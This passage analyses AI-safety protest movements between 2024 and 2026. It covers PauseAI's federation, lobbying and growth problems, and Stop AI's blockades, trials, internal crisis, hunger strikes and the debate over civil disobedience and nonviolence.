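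One participant in the Brussels conference, a software developer, wrote in a comment that he had joined the Discord server in January 2026 after watching a talk from the first PauseCon. In Brussels he met in person, for the first time, people who shared his fears, and by March he had quit his job to volunteer full time.

His story fits Han's view that friendship and real responsibility keep people involved. It also shows the problem with judging PauseCon by what its graduates do, because a person who travels to another country for a weekend of activism within weeks of joining would probably have become active anyway. The same doubt applies to James Lawson's Nashville students. PauseAI could learn more by comparing participants with people who applied but couldn't come.

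### The federation

PauseAI became a registered foundation in February 2024, but around twenty people still shared its leadership, and different ones attended each meeting. Decisions got lost on the Discord server. In 2025 PauseAI advertised four paid posts, including leaders for the British and French chapters. After the change of leadership that December, a small paid team took over and began reporting to a board that includes Meindertsma. Senior volunteers and chapter leaders now give their views through an advisory council. The team also moved decisions into a shared database, under the rule that anything not written down doesn't count.

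PauseAI then adopted a charter that made it a federation of self-governing chapters bound by shared founding documents. Each chapter accepts the same core values, mission statement, public positions, messaging guidance and code of conduct, which every member signs. Chapters can add to these documents but can't contradict them. The chapters decide almost everything else themselves, while the global team coordinates international campaigns.

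The global team can enforce this because each chapter uses the PauseAI name under a license that the team can revoke. The team also plans to take ownership of the web domains and social media accounts that chapters use, but had not finished by mid-2026. Local groups pass regional press requests to their national chapter, and important or national requests go to PauseAI's communications director.

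The license lets PauseAI disown a chapter that does something foolish, a power Extinction Rebellion lacked when a few of its members climbed onto London commuter trains. PauseAI can use this power only after the chapter has acted, and the threat of losing the name deters only people who want to keep it.

Da Rui and Fournes compare the federation to an octopus, most of whose neurons are in its arms. However, their post describes an advisory council but no vote by members on leaders or strategy. Two of Sunrise's founders came to think their movement needed such votes. PauseAI has avoided Sunrise's secrecy about who was in charge by publishing its structure, but its chapters may still want more say once they have their own money and staff, which the French chapter already has.

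### Letters to politicians

PauseAI wants chapters because its leaders think politicians need a reason to act on what they already believe. At PauseAI's February 2026 conference in the European Parliament, Belgian member Saskia Bricmont agreed with the group but asked for more public support. According to Petillo, Republicans and Democrats in Washington told Felix De Simone of PauseAI US much the same. One said they would act differently if they received ten letters in a week from constituents asking to slow AI down. A state representative gave Petillo a similar number.

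PauseAI US, which has three employees and is independent of the federation, has built much of its volunteer work around such requests. It holds letter-writing workshops on its own Discord server, timed to events such as the California legislature's hearings on SB 1047, an AI safety bill. By mid-2026 its main priority was getting volunteers to visit congressional offices in their home districts, according to a staff member's comment on da Rui and Fournes's post. *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, a fundraising appeal for the group, projected a budget of $440,000 a year, assuming no major expansion.

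Da Rui and Fournes explain the value of this work with the sociologist Charles Tilly's theory that movements impress politicians through a combination of worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. If 200 people in one district write to their representative about AI, their number matters, but so does whether they ask for the same thing, seem like sensible citizens, and seem likely to remember the issue at the next election. PauseAI relies mostly on the experienced volunteers who meet politicians in person to show worthiness, and expects everyone else to provide the other three.

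PauseAI's Activoice lets people send their representatives a personalized email in less than a minute. Petillo told the podcast that politicians look for evidence of effort, and that a short letter in the writer's own words is worth more than a click on a petition site. A thousand Activoice emails are therefore probably worth much less than a thousand handwritten letters. The emails may still be useful, since sending one can be a volunteer's first step and can identify people to invite to a meeting.

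Some readers of the post doubted that public support mattered as much as PauseAI thinks. One pointed out that the US government had banned Anthropic's Fable model without any visible public campaign. Fournes conceded that politicians can act without public pressure, but argued that a lasting treaty is different from a single order, which another leader can reverse overnight.

Another reader had not donated because the companies that matter are in the United States and China, where PauseAI has no chapters. He guessed that a treaty was three times as likely to come from pressure on American politicians as on Australian ones, but admitted he had no evidence for the number. An Australian volunteer agreed that approaching American policymakers directly would be best, but said Australians couldn't do that. Another commenter thought a proposal from a country outside the US-China rivalry might look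 less like surrender to either side. Da Rui and Fournes wanted chapters in Asia but had only begun to make contacts there.

### Organizers who train organizers

Da Rui and Fournes call their way of growing "recursive organising". Chapter leaders teach the people around them to do the work and help the best of them become leaders, who then do the same. This is organizing in Baker's sense, and in theory a group can grow very fast this way. Suppose 20 organizers each train two more in a year, and a third of all organizers then leave. At that rate, the group has 40 organizers after one year and 160 after three. If each organizer trains only one person a year and half of all organizers leave, the group still has 20 after three years. The loss rate therefore matters as much as the training, and PauseAI has not published its loss rate.

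Their second idea comes from the sociologist Damon Centola, who distinguishes simple from complex contagion. In simple contagion, people can catch a cold or hear news from one stranger. Joining a protest is a complex contagion because it might embarrass people, so they tend to wait until several people they trust have joined. Repeated contact from different friends persuades them where an advertisement would not. PauseAI therefore wants volunteers to make its case to their friends and colleagues, while it uses social media and news coverage to spread smaller requests.

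If Centola is right, it matters where volunteers live. Five volunteers who work at the same hospital can persuade a sixth, but five volunteers in five countries mostly know different people. PauseAI has often measured its growth by the number of countries it has reached. That suits a campaign for a treaty, which needs many governments, but a few large groups might recruit better than many tiny ones. The French chapter, however, launched ten local groups in about six months, which should give volunteers there more friends in the movement.

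Da Rui and Fournes also use Bill Moyer's theory that movements have four roles. Citizens are ordinary people who accept that the problem is real. Reformers work with governments and draft policy, as the advocacy group ControlAI does. Rebels force the issue into public view through defiance. Change agents organize citizens and gradually win over the majority. PauseAI holds protests but sees itself as a change agent, because it uses them to show how many respectable people want a pause. Moyer thought movements tend to stall if a role is missing.

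By Moyer's account, PauseAI needs rebels, but it forbids its own members from breaking the law, and Stop AI's founders left PauseAI over that rule. Da Rui and Fournes say they will refuse to work with anyone they expect to encourage violence. They treat Moyer's scheme as a rule of thumb, and it's reasonable for a small group to leave a dangerous role to others. But PauseAI can't control how the rebels behave, and the public may confuse two groups with similar names and demands.

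### The record and the money

By mid-2026 PauseAI had more than fifteen national groups, and about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer. It had spent less than $600,000 since 2023, an average of about $200,000 a year for the whole federation. That is less than half of PauseAI US's projected annual budget. Fournes noted in a comment that the Future of Life Institute spent $17 million in 2024, which is about 85 times PauseAI's yearly average.

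The federation ran its first coordinated campaign around an AI summit in India. Twelve chapters took part, and people sent thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries. The German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag and got 152 professors to sign a statement calling for limits on AI. In Britain, PauseAI got 60 policymakers to sign an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, after the company released a model without first giving the state AI safety institute access. Google gave the institute early access to a later model, and the letter may have helped, but nobody has shown that it did.

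Most of these figures count emails, signatures or meetings, so they are little help in estimating how many people PauseAI has turned into organizers. PauseAI had no participation figures before its first Activoice campaign. Applying to volunteer is only a first step, and da Rui and Fournes don't report how many applicants are still active three months later, so 200 applications a month could mean that the group is growing rapidly or that many volunteers soon leave.

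In comments on *One year of PauseAI UK*, a post from spring 2026, the group counted about 20 volunteers who gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 people who fairly reliably came to events. It hoped eventually to have 10,000 dedicated volunteers and gave itself about a 20% chance of getting there before AI transforms society. Even if the group doubled every year, growing from 20 to 10,000 would take about nine years, which is longer than many PauseAI members think they have.

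Counts of marchers are of limited use. Da Rui and Fournes call a February 2026 march in London the largest AI safety protest up to then, but they give its size as 300 in one place and only as "hundreds" in another. PauseAI organized the march with groups that campaign on the present harms of AI, so some marchers had come for other reasons.

PauseAI expected to run out of money in October 2026. Da Rui and Fournes wanted $300,000 a year to keep it running, about $1 million to grow as planned, and $3.5 million to grow much faster. Fournes was at least 80% confident that ten times the resources would produce a large and effective movement within two years, but he didn't explain how he arrived at that figure. PauseAI could fund its British chapter, PauseAI UK, only until the end of June, and at one point the chapter told donors it had about three months of money left.

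Soon after the appeal, Fournes announced a large donation that would keep PauseAI going for two more months. He said the organization would go back to being run by volunteers if it came close to running out of money again. PauseAI Australia said it could carry on without the global team because it didn't rely on that team's money.

PauseAI survived October, and its British chapter held a march in London on November 21. It's unclear whether it has enough money for 2027. In late November, Vael Gates, who founded Humans in Control, still described grassroots groups as very underfunded and wanted donors to act within weeks (Gates (2026), *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*). A federation with strong chapters can survive without its headquarters, but it would lose the people who check the message and run the trainings.

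### A surge in September 2026

Da Rui and Fournes argued that PauseAI had to be ready before a trigger event, because the moment of the whirlwind that followed would soon pass. They had set up a rapid-response system and used it once, when Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model. Volunteers found the group's message useful for explaining the release to others, but few had to deal with a large number of newcomers.

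In September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post drew more than 70 million views, according to the Resistbot petition *Enact AI Regulations Now!!*. Fournes urged people in AI safety to drop everything for a few days and contact journalists and politicians. Campaigners gathered outside Downing Street, as IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported. Foot found that tens of thousands of people had signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days.

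If 20,000 people had signed up, PauseAI could not have met each of them one-to-one. Half-hour meetings would have taken 10,000 hours, or 500 hours for each of the 20 regular volunteers PauseAI UK had in the spring. At three hours a month, that is nearly fourteen years. Mass trainings could have reached many more people at once, but in mid-2026 newcomers were already arriving faster than the federation could take them in, and in September Fournes described his group as "capacity constrained".

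Some of the new supporters came to later protests. Pause IA, the French chapter, planned a march in Paris for November 14 from the American embassy to the Chinese embassy. Boero (2026), in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris*, linked the route to the group's demand for a treaty. A week later, about 1,000 people marched in London, according to Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, and PauseAI called it its largest march yet. Turkey's state news agency reported only "hundreds" (Anadolu Ajansı, *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*).

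Even at the higher figure, at most one in twenty people who had signed up came to the march. That is a reasonable turnout for an online list, and many of those on it may have lived far from London. But the Englers would judge PauseAI by how many newcomers joined local groups and stayed. Sunrise could start new hubs quickly after the Pelosi sit-in partly because it had already trained a core of members. In September, PauseAI had the theory ready but too few trained people to use it.

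### Message drift

A maths teacher who helped found PauseAI Australia estimated, in a comment on the post, that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other harms or grievances involving AI. This was his own impression, and nobody has surveyed PauseAI's members. But if he is even roughly right, the group has a serious problem with message drift. Recursive organizing could make this worse. If each organizer passed on the argument accurately nine times in ten, 73% of people would receive it intact after three handovers and 59% after five.

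PauseAI deliberately recruits people who worry about jobs or data centers. It advises organizers to talk about automation when they visit trade unions and about energy use when they write to climate groups. In 2026 its chapters ran a campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job" to draw in people who had never thought about extinction. This is a sensible way to reach the public, since far more people fear losing their job than fear superintelligence. The plan then depends on volunteers leading each newcomer from worrying about jobs to worrying about superintelligence, which takes time and some understanding of a difficult argument.

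PauseAI's two main safeguards cover only what the organization says in public. Chapters must use its approved positions, and its communications staff handle important interviews. The Australian chapter focuses on extinction when talking to politicians and journalists. If someone raises data centers, its members stick to the facts and return to extinction. These measures don't change what the other half of its recruits care about or tell their friends.

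The safeguards also don't seem to have worked everywhere. A man who joined the February march in London complained that PauseAI's speaker never mentioned extinction, and said that its campaigns to contact members of Parliament also left it out. Da Rui and Fournes say that the chapters had largely planned their early 2026 work before the federation existed, so the speech wasn't a fair test of the new rules. The speech still shows how easily a chapter can leave out the central claim when it shares a stage with groups that don't believe it.

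The same man disputed the post's account of the citizens' assembly after the march. According to da Rui and Fournes, people who had come because of present-day harms agreed on a pause "of their own accord". He remembered people listing their concerns at tables of about eight, with extinction on some of the lists because some people had arrived already believing in it. The organizers had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march. His account is more detailed, and it gives no reason to think the march changed anyone's mind.

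People may not need to agree on why they want a pause. Petillo described PauseAI as a big tent that includes people who love technology and people who distrust it, and people from the left and the right. They can all write to the same politician with the same request. But their differences become a problem when a government offers less than a pause. A law that protected jobs but let companies keep building more powerful systems might satisfy half of the members and horrify the rest. Sunrise had a similar problem with the Green New Deal in 2020.

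PauseAI's demand has also changed. It started with the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month halt to training above a certain scale. By 2025 it wanted a pause for as long as necessary, and Petillo said it had to stay somewhat vague about what to slow down because the technology was changing so fast. Da Rui and Fournes go further and call the pause a means of preventing catastrophe that they would give up for a better one. That is honest, but it makes it harder for new volunteers to tell which parts of the demand are fixed.

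Another commenter relayed a worry from a private group chat that skilled politicians or companies could take over a movement PauseAI had built. The chat's example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created to restrain American railroads but which the railroads may have used to limit competition. AI companies could similarly set up a safety body that stopped their rivals' research and approved their own. PauseAI's leaders replied that a precise demand is harder to twist than a general mood, and that members would learn to watch for such tricks. They also expect a public movement against AI to form whether or not PauseAI builds one. That's a good reason to compete for the movement's members, though it doesn't show that PauseAI could keep control of the movement.

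The federation also has no control over PauseAI US, a separate organization that shares its name and operates in the country with the leading AI companies. PauseAI can revoke a chapter's license, but it can't make PauseAI US follow its messaging guidance. Several readers objected when da Rui and Fournes set the American group aside in one line. One thought either organization's actions would affect both reputations. Another refused to fund either because he objected to how Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, attacks people in AI safety by name. A member of her staff defended her for telling people that it is wrong to work at AI companies.

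In November 2026, AI researcher Katja Grace proposed a simpler safeguard, which she hoped would limit message drift (Grace 2026, in *Memo*). To join her planned group, Firebell, people would endorse a single statement that AI is a grave danger to everyone and should be treated as an emergency. Members would then spread the word and recruit others. This requirement would keep out people who care only about jobs, whom PauseAI does not exclude. But as Grace describes the statement, it would not require members to agree on what governments should do about the danger.

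## Stop AI, civil disobedience and nonviolent discipline, 2024–2026

Sam Kirchner, a former electrical technician from Seattle, and Guido Reichstadter, a jeweler from Florida, met through PauseAI and later broke with it over illegal protest. In February 2024, PauseAI US ran a protest outside OpenAI's San Francisco offices with Kirchner, who was campaigning under the name No AGI. The two men also wanted to chain themselves to the company's doors, but Holly Elmore would not allow it. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes her as saying "I kicked them out".

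They founded Stop AI that year. Its demands go far beyond a pause. In its proposal, Stop AI asks governments to destroy every general-purpose model as capable as GPT-4, disband the companies devoted to building them, and outlaw AI-generated text, images, audio and video.

### What Stop AI borrowed

Stop AI took its blockade tactics mainly from British climate groups, though the blockades also resemble civil rights sit-ins. In an October 2024 post about its plans, the group named Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil as inspirations, according to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. Just Stop Oil blocked British roads to demand an end to new oil and gas projects. In its proposal, Stop AI says Just Stop Oil won that demand in 2024 with far less than 1% of the population, and treats this as proof that roadblocks and barricades work.

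Just Stop Oil gets too much credit for the Labour Party's decision to stop licensing new oil and gas fields. Labour had promised this before it won the 2024 election, and larger environmental groups had also campaigned for it. In its proposal, Stop AI nevertheless concluded from this example that a small group could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centers. In the same proposal, it plans to bring 3.5% of Americans, about 12 million people, into peaceful protest. Techdirt cites a count of four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers at Stop AI.

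The link to the civil rights movement is weaker. Stop AI members consulted Gene Sharp's 1973 catalog of nonviolent methods, which includes sit-ins and seeking imprisonment. In 2026 supporters of Wynd Kaufmyn, an organizer who went to jail, called her the "Rosa Parks of AI risk", according to Note's *The first anti-AI protester to be jailed has a message for OpenAI*. Unlike Parks, who broke the segregation rule she was protesting, Kaufmyn broke a trespassing law she did not object to.

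Some of Stop AI's methods came from Reichstadter's earlier protests. Morgan (2026), who profiled him, reports that he had fasted over climate change in Miami and spent 28 hours on top of a Washington bridge to protest the Supreme Court's 2022 abortion ruling. He had more experience with risky solo protests than with building an organization.

### Blocking the doors

The organizers planned the blockades to get themselves put on trial. They would announce a date, sit down at an entrance, let the police arrest them, and come back after their release until a judge kept them in jail. At trial they would argue necessity, a defense that excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. They blocked the road outside OpenAI on September 12, 2024, and the company's entrance on September 24 and October 21.

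On February 22, 2025, Reichstadter ran a steel chain through the handles of OpenAI's front doors and locked it, and several protesters sat down in front. KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* reports that it was a Saturday and the offices were closed. Police told the protesters they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk, according to the SF District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering With Business After Chaining Doors*. The protesters refused, and officers cited them and cut the chain.

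Unlike the sit-ins and boycott in Nashville, chaining the doors of a closed office can't have cost its target much. Reichstadter defended the blockades by telling KQED that they had "gotten attention around the world". They did get a fair amount of publicity for a group of about twenty people.

### The trial as a platform

The defendants admitted blocking the doors. They said they wanted a trial because it would be the first time ordinary jurors had to consider whether AI might cause human extinction. In November 2025, a member of their defense team handed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, a subpoena during an onstage interview in San Francisco. The stunt made national news, but a court quashed the subpoena the next month.

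Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at a community college for more than 40 years, was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. About twenty supporters gathered on the steps of City Hall that morning, most of them in red. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that no other news outlet came. Kaufmyn blamed the short notice, since she had learned the date only the previous Thursday.

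Her lawyer planned to argue necessity, and Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, testified as an expert witness. The jury convicted her on all four counts in mid-2026. Either the judge kept the necessity defense from the jury or the jurors rejected it. Even if the jurors accepted Russell's testimony, the defense would have been hard to prove, because courts usually ask whether the defendant had a lawful alternative, and the police had offered her one a few feet away.

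The judge dismissed the charge of interfering with a business on First Amendment grounds and sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, seven of which she had to serve. He also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, she said the verdict "really made me disappointed in humans". She planned to lobby the city's supervisors next, starting with one she already knew.

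Kaufmyn's jailing attracted attention that the opening of the trial had not. When she turned herself in on August 14, IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) described her as the first person believed to have gone to jail for an anti-AI protest. Later jailings probably won't have the same novelty.

### Rules and training

Stop AI promised in its proposal never to turn violent and to condemn anyone who did. Its organizers said they would not work with activists who had other plans, and told critics that they did not allow even jokes about violence. They did not always meet this standard. In September 2024 Reichstadter wrote that if people treated AGI developers with precaution proportional to the danger, many "would have a bullet put through their head". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a longtime critic of both Stop AI and PauseAI, quoted the post in a Techdirt article. Reichstadter had a long record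 of peaceful protest, but a reader who didn't know him could easily have taken the sentence as permission for violence.

The Nashville students had stricter rules and far more preparation.

| | Nashville students, 1959–1960 | Stop AI, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | Months of role-play with mock attackers | None mentioned in its proposal or its statement on the 2025 crisis |
| Screening | Protesters had to accept beatings and jail beforehand | Refused people who planned violence |
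| Written rules | A page on how to sit, speak and report trouble | A general promise of nonviolence |
| Speech | No cursing back | Members cursed at critics online and at a conference speaker |
| Leadership | A leader in each store and witnesses nearby | The founders led the blockades and got arrested themselves |
| Outside support | Churches, lawyers, doctors, families | Defense lawyers, a few advisers and a shared house |

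Stop AI may have trained its members without publishing anything about it. It also had less to rehearse for, since its members faced police with bolt cutters rather than a mob. During the February blockade, they sat in front of the doors until officers removed them. Few groups now train the way James Lawson did. The War Resisters League (2026), an American pacifist organization, has a training agenda that gives 20 minutes to the planned action and 10 to guidelines for nonviolence. People can learn the rules in a session like that, but it is too short to show how they behave when frightened or angry.

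### The crisis of November 2025

In autumn 2025 Stop AI elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who goes by Yakko. Hall thought that people who get too scared "just kind of shut down", and wanted the group to talk about more than extinction. Levine and Kline's email experiments support his view. The change frustrated Kirchner, who walked out of a planning meeting in November.

Hall says that Kirchner later came back and demanded access to the group's money. When Hall refused, he says, Kirchner hit him several times in the head and told him, "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Morgan reports that Kirchner later apologized. Kirchner disappeared before a court could test Hall's account.

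On November 22, Stop AI published its own account of the events, which Techdirt reprints. It said that Kirchner had assaulted a member and renounced nonviolence, and that the victim feared he might get a weapon and use it on AI company employees. The group blocked his access to its money, told the police about its concerns and expelled him. Members met him later on the day of the assault, and he accepted responsibility. They were still in touch with him on the evening of November 20. The next morning they found his home unlocked and empty, and they warned security staff at the major AI companies.

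Other events of November 21 are well established. Kirchner had posted that he was no longer part of Stop AI. He missed a court hearing over the blockades, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. WIRED's *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices* reported that day that OpenAI had told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors and take off their badges when they left.

Kirchner's alleged threats are much less certain. According to Goldman, callers told police that he had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices to "murder people". WIRED found a police radio recording that included an allegation that he might have bought weapons. Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat and had not believed that he had a weapon or the means to get one. Transformer reported that the assaulted member had stopped Kirchner from trying to buy weapons, but the group mentioned in its statement only a refusal to give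 him money and a fear of what he might do with it. A senior member of OpenAI's security team told staff there was no sign of an active threat. Kirchner was still missing when Kaufmyn's trial began, and she used the livestream of her press conference to ask him to get in touch.

### What Stop AI changed

For its last public event of 2025, Stop AI held a vigil at City Hall instead of another blockade. Members called human life sacred and prayed for the protection of everyone, including people who work at AI companies. This moral case for nonviolence resembles Lawson's. Stop AI's earlier proposal had given a tactical reason, much like Extinction Rebellion's, rejecting violence because it "will not work". If Hall's account is right, Kirchner seems to have decided that nonviolence would not work.

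Stop AI also began to talk about surveillance, autonomous weapons and lost jobs as well as human extinction. Kaufmyn told Morgan that members of Extinction Rebellion were mentoring the group in "regenerative culture", their term for looking after one another. By April 2026 Stop AI had five coleaders.

Stop AI was less clear about who belonged to it. Reichstadter left in August 2025 amid internal disputes, by Morgan's account, while the group later said it had removed him. Yet he spoke at Kaufmyn's press conference in 2026, and Gazetteer SF described him as the best-known activist affiliated with the group. Expelling people does little to enforce a group's rules if they keep appearing at its events.

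### What training could have prevented

Lawson's workshops taught students to stay calm while strangers attacked them. Kirchner had already shown similar restraint when he took part in blockades and faced arrest without reported violence. By Hall's account, he lost control in an argument with a colleague about messaging and money, after months of believing that everyone he loved might soon die. Friends said he was consumed by the thought that AI might harm his sister. Kaufmyn could tell he was depressed and wanted to help him, but found him guarded.

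Longer training might have helped indirectly. People who meet every week for months to discuss what frightens them learn how the others react, and may notice sooner when someone changes. Lawson's workshops also gave students practice in losing arguments, since they debated strategy at length. The Nashville students had ministers, teachers and parents around them who weren't in the movement's inner circle. By contrast, several of Stop AI's members had moved to the Bay Area for the cause and shared a house in West Oakland, so they lived with people they quarreled with in the group.

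Screening would probably not have caught the problem, since Kirchner was a founder and would have done the screening. A welfare procedure might have worked better. PauseAI's *Safeguarding Protocol* tells members to report signs of distress or sudden changes in behavior to a named person, even if they aren't certain anything is wrong. This gives a worried friend a way to act before anyone gets hurt. But it can't make a guarded person accept help, and training can't treat a mental health crisis.

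After the alleged assault, Stop AI acted responsibly. It protected the money, called the police and warned the companies, although this was bound to embarrass the group. Expelling Kirchner was hard to avoid, but it cut him off from the people who knew him best.

### Hunger strikes

A hunger strike needs only one person, so it appeals to movements with few members. Reichstadter had already fasted for two weeks in 2022 to press the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency. On September 1, 2025, he set up a folding chair outside Anthropic's headquarters and stopped eating. He wanted the company to stop developing AI and use its resources to negotiate an end to the AI race. He also wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to explain what right he had to risk other people's lives. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* reported that Reichstadter would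 continue until Amodei met him.

Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet began fasting outside Google DeepMind in London a few days later. Trazzi asked only that DeepMind halt development if its competitors did the same. After fainting, he stopped on the advice of two doctors. Reichstadter ended his fast after 30 days, saying his body was beginning to shut down. Several national outlets covered the strikes, but neither company responded.

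Gandhi fasted largely to move people who already revered him, but an AI company has no such tie to a stranger fasting on the sidewalk. Reichstadter may have been trying to reach Anthropic's employees instead. He told Sheremet the story of Sodom, which God agreed to spare for ten righteous people, and added, "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic". His appeal had some basis, since many people at Anthropic share his fears, but no employee is known to have quit because of him.

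Elliot Callender revived the tactic on November 23, 2026, when he began a fast outside the same building. He called on Anthropic to stop work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. His other demands included ending all AI training and spending at least 80% of the company's cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty, according to *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026). Several people fasted with him on Thanksgiving.

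TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reported that Callender listed eight conditions and promised to end the hunger strike if Anthropic met any one of them. This was shrewder than Reichstadter's approach because it gave the company an easy way to end the protest. One condition was a warning that "AI might kill everyone". Amodei had already signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so the warning would be a small concession for Anthropic, but it would also change very little.

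*Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that Callender was prepared to fast for more than 40 days and then target OpenAI. He argued that a fast that long would be bad press for Anthropic. It could also kill him, and a company that gave in to one hunger striker would have to expect others. He was still fasting on December 2.

### The argument over barricades

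That day, Pho asked whether the AI safety movement was ready to move from hunger strikes to human barricades. Some protesters had already started to do so. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* that 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours in August 2026 before being removed. In early November, about a dozen members of three activist groups, including Climate Defenders and Planet Over Profit, entered the lobby of Anthropic's New York office. They were protesting against AI billionaires and the company's upcoming public offering, according to Pak (2026) in *Activists take over the Anthropic lobby in NYC*.

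On November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people demonstrated outside its San Francisco headquarters. Police arrested at least four, including Reichstadter, for blocking the front doors. The crowd was much bigger than the one Stop AI had drawn to Kaufmyn's trial, but Pho (2026), in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, noted that it had thinned out greatly by the time of the arrests.

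Supporters of blockades can argue that people who believe there is an emergency should act accordingly. Onlookers may reasonably doubt a warning of human extinction from someone who keeps to a normal routine. A blockade also gives photographers something to photograph and forces a company to either call the police or tolerate the protest.

Sustained blockades require many people willing to be arrested. If police arrest four people at each blockade, a group that blocks one entrance on each of the 21 working days in a month would face 84 arrests. A group of 19 people would face an average of more than four arrests each, and court orders make each repeat arrest riskier. In December 2025, police arrested Reichstadter at OpenAI for allegedly violating an order to stay away, and he was in jail without bond the next day. Nashville's students could keep going because new volunteers replaced the ones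 in jail.

Even 84 arrests would close only one door. AI researchers can use another entrance or work from home, and the computers that train the models are usually elsewhere. Small barricades can therefore embarrass a company or recruit protesters, but they can't stop its research, contrary to what Stop AI's proposal suggested.

### The radical flank effect

Barricades might still help by changing how the public sees the movement's moderate groups. A radical flank effect is the effect that a movement's radical groups have on support for its moderate ones. It can be good if the radicals make the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or bad if the public blames the whole movement for what the radicals do.

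The best-known evidence from recent climate protest concerns Just Stop Oil, whose members climbed onto gantries above the M25, the motorway around London, in November 2022 and disrupted traffic for several days. *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) uses YouGov surveys of a representative sample of 1,415 British people, taken before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth.

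A rise of 2.6 percentage points is small, about 37 people in the sample. The study also had no comparison group of people who had missed the protests, because nearly everyone in Britain could see them on the news. The annual UN climate summit opened in Egypt the same week and might have raised support for environmental groups by itself. The link with awareness makes the radical flank explanation more plausible, but people who follow climate news closely could have become more aware of both groups at once.

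The result may not carry over to AI, for several reasons. Just Stop Oil was famous, while Stop AI has trouble getting reporters to a press conference. Friends of the Earth was a household name that half the public already supported, and nobody would confuse it with Just Stop Oil, but people may well confuse PauseAI with Stop AI. Most Britons also accepted that climate change was real, so a disruptive protest led them to question only the tactics. A disruptive protest about AI might also make people doubt that AI is dangerous.

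It's also unclear who the moderates are. Kirchner once said that people in AI might see PauseAI as radical, though the general public would not. PauseAI's marches might therefore make lobbyists such as ControlAI look moderate, which would give the movement a radical flank without any lawbreaking. The survey also covered a nonviolent group, and Wasow's findings on 1968 suggest that a violent flank does far more harm than one that blocks traffic.

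### Lawful and unlawful protest

In a statement after the lockdown that WIRED had reported, PauseAI US explained why it kept its distance. Its volunteers sign an agreement to stay nonviolent and obey the law. Organizers consult the authorities before a protest, turn away signs that show blood or could otherwise suggest violence, and assign someone to keep the sidewalk clear. The group wants to deliver "a moral message, never a threat". PauseAI's *Protesters' Code of Conduct* adds the practical reason that violence is the quickest way to undermine the cause.

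These rules make sense for a group that sends volunteers to meet members of Congress, who don't want to be seen with people facing criminal charges. But a group can ban violence without banning trespassing. Hundreds of Nashville students broke the law and stayed disciplined, which made their protest more persuasive.

Stop AI's case rests on urgency. Kaufmyn told KQED that she saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years, and asked what anyone else would do if they believed that. Kirchner argued in 2024 that a criminal record would not matter if everyone was about to die. This is a strong argument for accepting a week in jail, but it could also justify much more extreme acts, since almost any act looks small beside human extinction. Stop AI therefore needs a separate reason to rule out violence, and the vigil's message that every life is sacred is a firmer reason than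 a prediction about which tactics work.

The disagreement became more pressing in April 2026, when someone tried to firebomb Altman's home. PauseAI obeys the law, but it was still associated with the attack because the 20-year-old suspect had posted 34 messages on its Discord server over two years. The group said none of them explicitly called for violence. Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalize anxious young people even when nobody advocates violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it was wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups and warned that ignoring people's concerns could make things worse.

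Valerie Sizemore, a coleader of Stop AI, saw the attack as a reason to keep organizing, because peaceful protest would "give people something other than violence to do". Months earlier, the suspect had visited Stop AI's online forum, introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped using the forum. The rule kept talk of violence out of the group, but it also gave members no reason to keep talking to him.

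## Climate organizers start AI campaigns, 2026

By the autumn of 2026, three people who co-founded the climate group 350.org in 2008 were campaigning on AI. Jon Warnow ran Humans in Control, Phil Aroneanu ran Irreplaceable, and Bill McKibben wanted an entirely new movement. In *We Need a Human Environmentalism to Fight AI's Assault on Meaning*, McKibben (2026) argued that AI threatens to make people irrelevant by intruding on the activities that give their lives meaning.

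PauseAI's first volunteers had mostly learned to organize by trial and error, whereas Warnow and Aroneanu had campaigned for many years and knew plenty of people who could help.

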